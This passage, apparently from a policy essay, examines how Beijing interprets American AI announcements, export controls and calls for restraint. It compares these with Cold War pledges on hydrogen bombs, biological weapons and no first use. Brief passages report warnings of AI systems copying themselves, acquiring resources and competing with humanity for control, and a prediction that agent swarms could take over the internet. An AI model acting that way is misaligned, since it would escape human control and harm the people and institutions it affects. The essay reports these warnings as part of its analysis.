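An episode from July 2026 helps to separate the two explanations. American officials accused Chinese companies of secretly copying American models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's answers. Treasury Secretary Bessent threatened to sanction the companies and add them to the Entity List, which restricts what American firms can sell them. China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of "AI hegemonism" and promised "all necessary measures" if the United States caused substantive harm to Chinese interests, according to TAG24's *China slams US over "AI hegemonism"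 and forced labor tariffs, vows retaliation*. A month earlier, when China faced no specific threat, a Foreign Ministry spokeswoman had said only that AI should not become an arena of confrontation, as Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026) reports.

Bessent's threat was also only words, so Beijing cannot have been reserving its sharper statements for things already built. Golden Dome and the threatened sanctions would each take something from China, either its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack or its companies' access to American technology. This suggests that an American AGI program would draw a strong reaction if Chinese leaders believed it would take something important from them, and a mild one if they regarded it as a research budget with an ambitious name. A strong reaction might resemble what Victor Gao, the vice president of a Chinese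 think tank, said in September 2026. He said that China "will never allow any country in this world to achieve AI dominance", according to *AI becomes the new arms race* (2026), and hinted that China could use its control of rare earth metals to enforce this. He does not speak for the government, but an announcement that openly promised dominance would make his position much easier to defend in Beijing.

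### Chips as a competing explanation

Export controls can explain much of what China has done in AI since 2022, without reference to American speeches. For example, the science ministry announced the supercomputing network six months after the October 2022 controls. The network was meant partly to share computing power between places with plenty and places with too little, and partly to encourage Chinese software. Li and Yang put tighter technology restrictions first among the challenges they expected from Stargate, ahead of competition for markets and talent. Xi has said that AI will determine whether China can compete globally, and has pressed for a self-sufficient industry, according to Mint (2026). At a conference in July 2026 he complained about "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, which Mint interprets as a criticism of the chip bans.

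The two explanations predict somewhat different behavior. A country short of chips would build its own, pool what it has and try to get more out of each one. A country alarmed by an American AGI program would be more likely to use its best chips for a few enormous training runs, even if factories and hospitals had to wait for chips. China's visible conduct looks more like the first. But either motive would lead to higher spending and a push for independence, and a government could easily have both.

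The controls are not entirely separate from the announcements either, because they were partly motivated by the belief that AGI could bring lasting dominance. A planner in Beijing who wondered why the United States would give up billions of dollars in sales could have arrived at the same belief without reading any speeches. In Fearon's terms, the controls were a sunk-cost signal, since American companies lost the business whatever happened next. China may have learned more from them about how highly Washington rated AI than from the commission's report or the Genesis order. By the same reasoning, Trump's decisions to loosen the controls should have been reassuring.

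The most direct reaction to something already built was China's response to Mythos, an Anthropic product released in 2026 that can find security flaws in software automatically. Mint reports that Beijing was alarmed and pushed Chinese companies to match it. In August one of them, Z.AI, claimed that it had. These companies were already trying to catch up with American models, so Mythos probably changed their priorities more than their direction. Still, the response took months and had a specific target, much like the Soviet answer to the anti-satellite test. If Chinese leaders watch American companies' products this closely, a crash program might alarm them most when it first demonstrates something their own companies cannot do.

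### Is Beijing pursuing AGI?

A Chinese government would learn less from an American announcement if it were already racing to AGI than if it saw AI mainly as an industry. The clearest recent statement from a senior official is an article that Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published in state media in September 2026. He called AI the "core engine of a new round of technological revolution" and the main battleground of China's rivalry with the United States. He also warned that foreign adversaries could use it against Communist Party rule, critical infrastructure, data security and the military.

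Chen was describing a race, but the passages Mint reports do not mention AGI or an irreversible lead. "Core engine" is the language of industrial policy, and "main battleground" could describe competition over chips and markets as easily as competition over superintelligence. The article is harder to interpret because Chen heads the ministry that runs much of China's spying. If China's leaders thought superintelligence would be decisive, he would be among the first to know but also among the least likely to publish it.

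Another part of the Chinese government, the cyberspace regulator, has come closer to the subject. In its 2025 AI safety framework, it warned of "sudden, unexpected leaps in intelligence" that could let AI acquire resources on its own, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. Leaders who took the warning seriously would have some reason to prefer mutual restraint to a race, and to fear an American crash program even if they trusted Washington.

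Several Chinese companies have more ambitious plans than their government does. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.AI (also known as Zhipu), told employees in July 2026 that the company would spend the next two years working on AI systems that can improve themselves. He also promised billions of dollars for "extreme safety governance", including research on how AI makes decisions. Self-improving AI would be a big step toward the intelligence recursion that Hendrycks and Khoja want to treat as grounds for sabotage. An American official could reasonably ask why Beijing permits such a project if it fears losing control, though Washington permits American companies to attempt much the same thing.

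Z.AI's plan is evidence about only one company. The evidence about the state still points toward catching up with American models and using AI in the economy, with no visible program aimed at AGI itself. Mint reports that researchers at Chinese laboratories said they trailed American ones by months or more, and that some saw an existential threat as a distant concern. This does not rule out a secret program. Anyone who relied on public statements in December 1985 would have concluded that Moscow had no "Star Wars" research. Even a careful study of Soviet spending might not have revealed it, because D-20 and SK-1000 consisted largely of projects the government was already funding. A Chinese AGI program assembled from existing work at Z.AI, DeepSeek and Alibaba would be hard to detect for the same reason.

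## Have rivals believed renunciations and calls for restraint?

A state that keeps building a weapon after its rival has renounced it may think the rival is lying, or it may believe the rival and see a chance to get ahead. These motives look the same from outside, but a more convincing promise would reassure a state that doubted its rival and only encourage one that hoped to take the lead.

### The hydrogen bomb pledge that Stalin never received

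After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, some American scientists and officials called for a crash program to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful. The Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the American weapons program, asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, whether to start one. At the end of October, all eight members present advised against it. Six of them thought the United States should never build the weapon and hoped other countries would follow its example. They also doubted that an American hydrogen bomb would deter the Soviet Union from building one.

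The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in a solemn pledge not to develop the hydrogen bomb. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because instruments would probably detect a test and the United States could answer a violation with the atomic bombs it already had. But the committee also recommended making more atomic bombs, including some for the battlefield, so a Soviet official who heard about the pledge would also have seen the American arsenal growing.

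President Truman never made the offer. On January 31, 1950, he asked his advisers whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. They said yes, and he decided within minutes to go ahead. He announced the same day that work would continue on all forms of atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb.

Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his *Memoirs* (1990) that Stalin and Lavrentiy Beria, who oversaw the Soviet project, already understood the weapon's potential and that nothing could have persuaded them to stop. He thought they would have taken American restraint either for a cunning trick or for stupidity or weakness, and would have pressed on in either case, to avoid the trap or to profit from the mistake. If he was right, a more convincing pledge would not have helped, because Stalin would have taken a pledge he believed as a sign of weakness.

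Sakharov knew the Soviet project from the inside, but he had not taken part in Stalin's decisions. According to sakharov.space's *Cold War. Hydrogen Bomb*, he entered the country's political and military elite only after the bomb test of August 1953. By then Stalin was dead and Beria was under arrest.

Beria distrusted even documents his own agents had stolen, so he is unlikely to have taken an American president at his word. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *David Holloway’s Interview*, Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, recounts that a secret British report on the feasibility of an atomic bomb reached Moscow through a spy in October 1941. Moscow did nothing with it, partly because the German army was approaching, but apparently also because Beria thought the material from his British spies was too good to be true and suspected disinformation.

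Stalin had also committed enormous resources to nuclear weapons. Holloway estimates that the Soviet atomic project had at most about 1,000 people in early 1945. After Hiroshima, Stalin turned it into a crash program, and in January 1946 he told its scientific director to spare no expense, although the war had killed 26 or 27 million Soviet citizens. By 1951 more than 600,000 people were working on the project, about 200,000 of them in Eastern Europe, mostly mining uranium.

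Soviet work on the hydrogen bomb was under way long before Truman's announcement. A group under the physicist Yakov Zeldovich had been studying such a weapon since 1946, and a second group under Igor Tamm joined the work in June 1948, 16 months before Oppenheimer's committee met. But these two small groups of theorists were much smaller than a crash program. According to a history by the Soviet weapons physicist German Goncharov, the Soviet government ordered a hydrogen bomb on February 26, 1950, less than four weeks after Truman spoke. An American pledge might have delayed that order, even if it could not have prevented the research.

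Herbert York, the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, argued in *The Advisors* (1976) that the United States could have safely followed the committee's advice even if the Soviet Union had gone ahead. The Soviet "layer cake" bomb of August 1953 had the force of 400,000 tons of TNT. The previous November, the United States had tested a 500,000-ton bomb that used no fusion. The Soviet Union first tested a bomb of more than a million tons in November 1955. York thought that an American program begun after a Soviet test could have caught up before Moscow gained a dangerous advantage.

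York and Sakharov can both be right, because York asked how much a failed offer would have hurt the United States, while Sakharov asked whether Stalin would have accepted it. Suppose Washington would have gained 10 from mutual restraint and lost 1 by falling a little behind. The offer was then worth making if its chance of success was above 1 in 11, or about 9 percent. If falling behind would have meant a loss of 10, the chance had to be above 50 percent. Sakharov would have put it near zero. If he was right, the offer was not worth making in either case, though on York's view its failure would have done little harm.

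In 1952, a panel whose secretary was McGeorge Bundy, later President Kennedy's national security adviser, suggested postponing the first American hydrogen bomb test while Washington sought a ban on such tests. Bundy complained in *Danger and Survival* (1988) that Truman's government never seriously explored an agreement. A test ban might have worked better than a pledge because it would have required very little trust from either side. Breaking it would have meant setting off an explosion that others could detect from thousands of miles away. A training run leaves no fallout, so a state that renounced an AGI crash program would have to offer its rivals some other evidence.

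### Nixon gives up biological weapons

On November 25, 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, dispose of its stocks and confine its research to defensive work such as vaccines. He did not wait for the Soviet Union to do the same. The Army destroyed the stocks over the next few years.

The Soviet Union publicly reciprocated this unilateral step. It had insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but in 1971 it agreed to a separate treaty on biological weapons, and in 1972 both countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention. The convention banned developing and possessing such weapons but did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own program into the largest in history. In 1973 it set up Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that developed weapons from diseases such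 as plague and smallpox.

Ken Alibek, who was Biopreparat's deputy head before moving to the United States in 1992, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon at all. They knew the Americans had ordered the destruction of their stocks and dismissed researchers, but concluded that the program had gone deeper into hiding.

Alibek is a good source on what people inside the program told each other, but a weaker one on why it grew. He joined Biopreparat in 1975, two years after its creation, and his colleagues had an obvious reason to believe the Americans were cheating, since it made their own work seem defensive. In his memoirs, Igor Domaradskij, a senior scientist in the program, put more weight on warnings to the leadership from prominent Soviet biologists that the country was falling behind in molecular biology. The Kataev papers, which reveal much about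 the Soviet response to "Star Wars", also contain documents on biological weapons, but mostly from the 1980s. The papers that might show what Soviet leaders thought of Nixon's promise when they approved the expansion remain closed.

The Soviets had reasonable grounds to doubt Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons. Nixon knew he was giving up very little. William Safire, one of his speechwriters, recalled him saying that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. A Soviet analyst could have taken this as a reason to think the promise sincere, since Nixon had no need to cheat to keep a weapon he did not want. But such a small sacrifice could not show that he would also give up something valuable. The United States also kept its defensive laboratories, which would have to grow anthrax to develop a vaccine against it.

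In 1975 the CIA admitted to a Senate committee that it had kept a small amount of shellfish toxin despite Nixon's order to destroy such poisons. This was nothing like a weapons program, but it showed that a president's renunciation does not guarantee that every part of the government will comply.

American intelligence may also have told Moscow that the promise was false. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and Cold War historian, reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2000 that the United States had used double agents to feed Soviet intelligence false reports of a secret American biological weapons program. David Wise's *Cassidy's Run*, published the same year, describes a similar operation in which an American sergeant passed misleading documents on nerve gas to Soviet agents. If Garthoff is right, it would have been sensible for Soviet analysts to believe what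 looked like stolen secrets over a public promise that anyone could have made.

The effect of these reports is uncertain. No available Soviet document shows that they led the leadership to expand the program, and the scientists' lobbying might have been enough without them. But an American government that renounced an AGI crash program could easily make the same mistake. An intelligence agency might want Beijing to think American AI was further along than it was, perhaps to make China waste money, and might act without consulting the diplomats.

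### Sixty years of no first use

On the day of its first nuclear test in October 1964, China promised not to use nuclear weapons first at any time or under any circumstances. It has repeated the promise ever since. In this case, China made the renunciation and the United States had to decide whether to believe it.

Many American officials do not believe China's pledge never to use nuclear weapons first. In 2020 Admiral Charles Richard, then the commander of American nuclear forces, told senators that he could "drive a truck through" the policy. The Pentagon's reports on the Chinese military suggest that Beijing might consider using nuclear weapons first if a conventional attack threatened its nuclear forces, or if defeat in a war over Taiwan endangered Communist Party rule.

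Chinese statements have added to doubts about China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first. In 2005 a general, Zhu Chenghu, told foreign journalists that China might respond with nuclear weapons if the United States attacked its territory with conventional ones. He said he was giving his own opinion. In 2013 a defense white paper left the promise out, and American experts debated whether the policy had changed. Chinese officials said it had not, and later papers included the promise again. Omitting a pledge that people expect to see repeated can alarm them, even if it was left out only to shorten the document.

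American skeptics can also cite the Soviet Union, which promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first. Warsaw Pact documents that became public after the Cold War included plans for the early use of nuclear weapons in Europe, and Russia dropped the promise in 1993.

The best evidence that China's promise not to use nuclear weapons first is sincere is that for decades it had a small arsenal and usually kept its warheads apart from its missiles, which made it poorly prepared for a surprise attack. But the promise also gave up little, since a country with a few dozen vulnerable weapons had strong reasons not to start a nuclear war with a superpower anyway. It gives up more now that China has more options. By the Pentagon's estimates, China had more than 600 warheads in 2024 and will have over 1,000 by 2030, and it has built hundreds of new missile silos. A bigger arsenal is compatible with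 no first use, since it is harder to destroy in a first strike, but it weakens the evidence that used to support the promise.

China has kept its promise not to use nuclear weapons first for 62 years, yet the promise has persuaded few American planners. The record is weak evidence of sincerity because China has seldom had a strong reason to break the promise. Suppose an analyst in 1964 saw a 50 percent chance that the promise was sincere, and thought that an insincere China would have a 0.5 percent chance of using nuclear weapons first in any year. An insincere China would then have a 73 percent chance of keeping the promise for 62 years, so the record should raise the analyst's confidence only from 50 to 58 percent. If the yearly chance were 2 percent, the analyst's confidence should rise to 78 percent, because China would have kept the promise despite more temptation.

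The same reasoning applies to a state that renounces an AGI crash program before anyone can build AGI. Each year that it keeps the promise gives its rivals a little more evidence that it is sincere, but they would learn the most from the years when success seems close.

China's pledge not to use nuclear weapons first still has some use despite American doubts. It gives Chinese officers an official reason to keep weapons off alert, and gives foreign governments grounds to object if the policy changes. Beijing has also asked the other nuclear powers to make the same promise, and Russia and China made it to each other in 1994. The United States has always refused, partly because allies such as Japan rely on its nuclear protection. Chinese officials often cite this refusal when Americans ask them to negotiate over nuclear weapons.

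### "Slow down" as a plan to hold China back

The closest recent test in AI came from a company, when Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay on September 12, 2026, calling for slower AI development. According to WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), he predicted that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within 6 to 12 months unless researchers agreed to slow down. He wrote that a global slowdown would need China's cooperation, but also that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger to the world and that the United States should keep restricting sales of the most advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

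The next day a Global Times editorial called the essay "a 'Cold War playbook' for the AI sector" and said it hid containment of China behind talk of global security. On Monday Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, was milder, saying that fearmongering and "vicious competition" served nobody's interest and that all parties should work together on AI. He criticized Amodei's comments about China but did not reject the idea of slowing down.

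The text easily supported the hostile reading. Amodei was asking China to join a slowdown that would leave the United States ahead, while American export controls made it harder for China to catch up. His request also came a few days after the FBI and two other American agencies had accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to copy American models. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that Beijing would naturally ask what cooperation on safety meant if Washington also denied China computing power.

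Three days after the editorial, a Global Times news article went further. Qi (2026), *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, quoted Chinese experts who said that Amodei and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, both wanted to contain China and preserve American dominance, despite their opposite positions. Johnson had just said that a moratorium on AI would hand the advantage to China. Ma Jihua, a telecom analyst, said that no company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running." Li Yong, a trade researcher, thought the talk of danger gave companies an excuse for having spent so much without gaining an overwhelming lead.

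If these experts meant what they said, no American statement about the pace of AI could reassure them, because they drew the same conclusion from a call to stop and a refusal to stop. A state newspaper selected these experts, but their suspicions had some basis. Amodei told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down as well, so a reader in Beijing might reasonably conclude that the offer to slow down would last only until American companies felt threatened.

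A Chinese newspaper called the proposed slowdown a scheme to keep China behind, while President Trump called the effort to get his administration to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. If both sides judge restraint mainly by the lead it leaves them, each can sincerely believe that the other would gain.

Trump's reaction also meant that Amodei could not deliver what he was offering. He could slow his own company, and according to the Indian news agency ANI, Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside it. Although Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk voiced agreement, Amodei could not bind his competitors or the US government. The episode is therefore weak evidence about how Beijing would read a president who renounced a crash program and asked for nothing. It is better evidence about how Beijing would read proposals that combine restraint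 with export controls, as many American proposals do.

### The dialogue that followed

The two governments held talks despite the public suspicion. Within about ten days, Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent held what China's Commerce Ministry called the first US–China dialogue on AI under the trade talks, as Wallstreetcn's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* (2026) reports. They met in New York during the eighth round of those talks. Xi and Trump then agreed in Washington to set up the incident channel and continue the dialogue. On September 28, Beijing called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

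Chinese officials were willing to discuss AI risks with a US government they accused of trying to contain China. They did not have to believe an American promise to do so, because Washington had not made one and both governments could keep building whatever they liked.

The choice of Bessent and He as negotiators links AI safety to trade. They also bargain over tariffs and minerals, so a quarrel about chips can easily spread to the AI talks. According to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on November 10 that the dialogue would help "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Two days later a China Daily editorial, *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026), welcomed dialogue but accused Washington of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting technology exports to China.

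On November 16, days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department tightened the restrictions again. The new rules cover foreign data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that such rentals would supply nearly a third of China's advanced computing power by the end of 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. China's Commerce Ministry said the rules violated understandings between the two leaders and threatened countermeasures.

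Trump and Xi still reached an understanding in Shenzhen that humans should take part in military decisions involving AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. Bessent said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. That may be why it was possible, since neither president had to give up chips, data centers or models.

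Beijing did not retaliate at once. On November 24 it extended its suspension of a ban on exporting gallium and other important minerals to the United States. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Commerce Ministry, told The Straits Times that China was having "some patience" while Washington decided what it wanted to do. In September he had told the Global Times that Americans always expect other countries to treat them as they would treat others. He had probably not changed his opinion of American motives much by November, but he saw reasons to wait.

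The next session of the AI dialogue was due on November 27, according to the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days earlier, Gilad Abiri, who wrote *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, proposed in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) that the two countries discuss what developers must do before they release a system. As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced that the session took place or was postponed, though it may have happened quietly. On December 4, Guo Jiakun warned against a "technological iron curtain", according to Anews' *China warns against tech iron curtain of export controls* (2026). By then Beijing had also proposed its own export controls on Chinese AI tools that can hack and were trained on sensitive data.

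### Cost, checks and demands

In these cases, rivals' responses might have depended on what the speaker gave up, whether outsiders could check, and what the speaker demanded in return.

| Case | Cost to the speaker | Outside checks | Demands attached | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi and Rabi's pledge, 1949 | High if the weapon proved decisive | Instruments could probably detect a test | Other countries join | None, because Truman never offered it |
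| Nixon's renunciation, 1969 | Low | None | None | A treaty in public, a bigger weapons program in secret |
| China's no-first-use pledge, 1964 | Low at first, higher as its arsenal grew | Spies could see some of its forces but not its intentions | None, though China asks others to match it | American planners discount it |
| Amodei's call, 2026 | Potentially high for AI companies | Evaluators inside Anthropic | China slows down too and accepts chip controls | Chinese state media call it containment |

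Whether an announcement comes with demands seems to affect what a rival says about it in public. The Soviet Union could endorse Nixon's step without losing anything, but Beijing could not easily praise an essay that asked Washington to keep restricting China's access to chips. Yet although Moscow's public response was friendly, its secret response was by far the worst. A Chinese government that welcomed an unconditional American renunciation might believe it no more than the Global Times believed Amodei.

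Nixon and Mao renounced things they had little reason to do, and nobody in these cases gave up something that might have decided a war. Giving up something that important might have persuaded their rivals, but these cases do not test that. A government would likewise find it easiest to renounce AGI while it thought the technology was far off or useless, and a rival would have good reason to discount the renunciation on those grounds.

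Inspection persuaded a doubter at least once. In December 1991, 22 years after Nixon's speech, Alibek joined a Soviet delegation that toured former American biological weapons sites. He had expected to find a hidden program and came home convinced that there wasn't one. By his account, Soviet officials still wanted the delegation to report that one existed.
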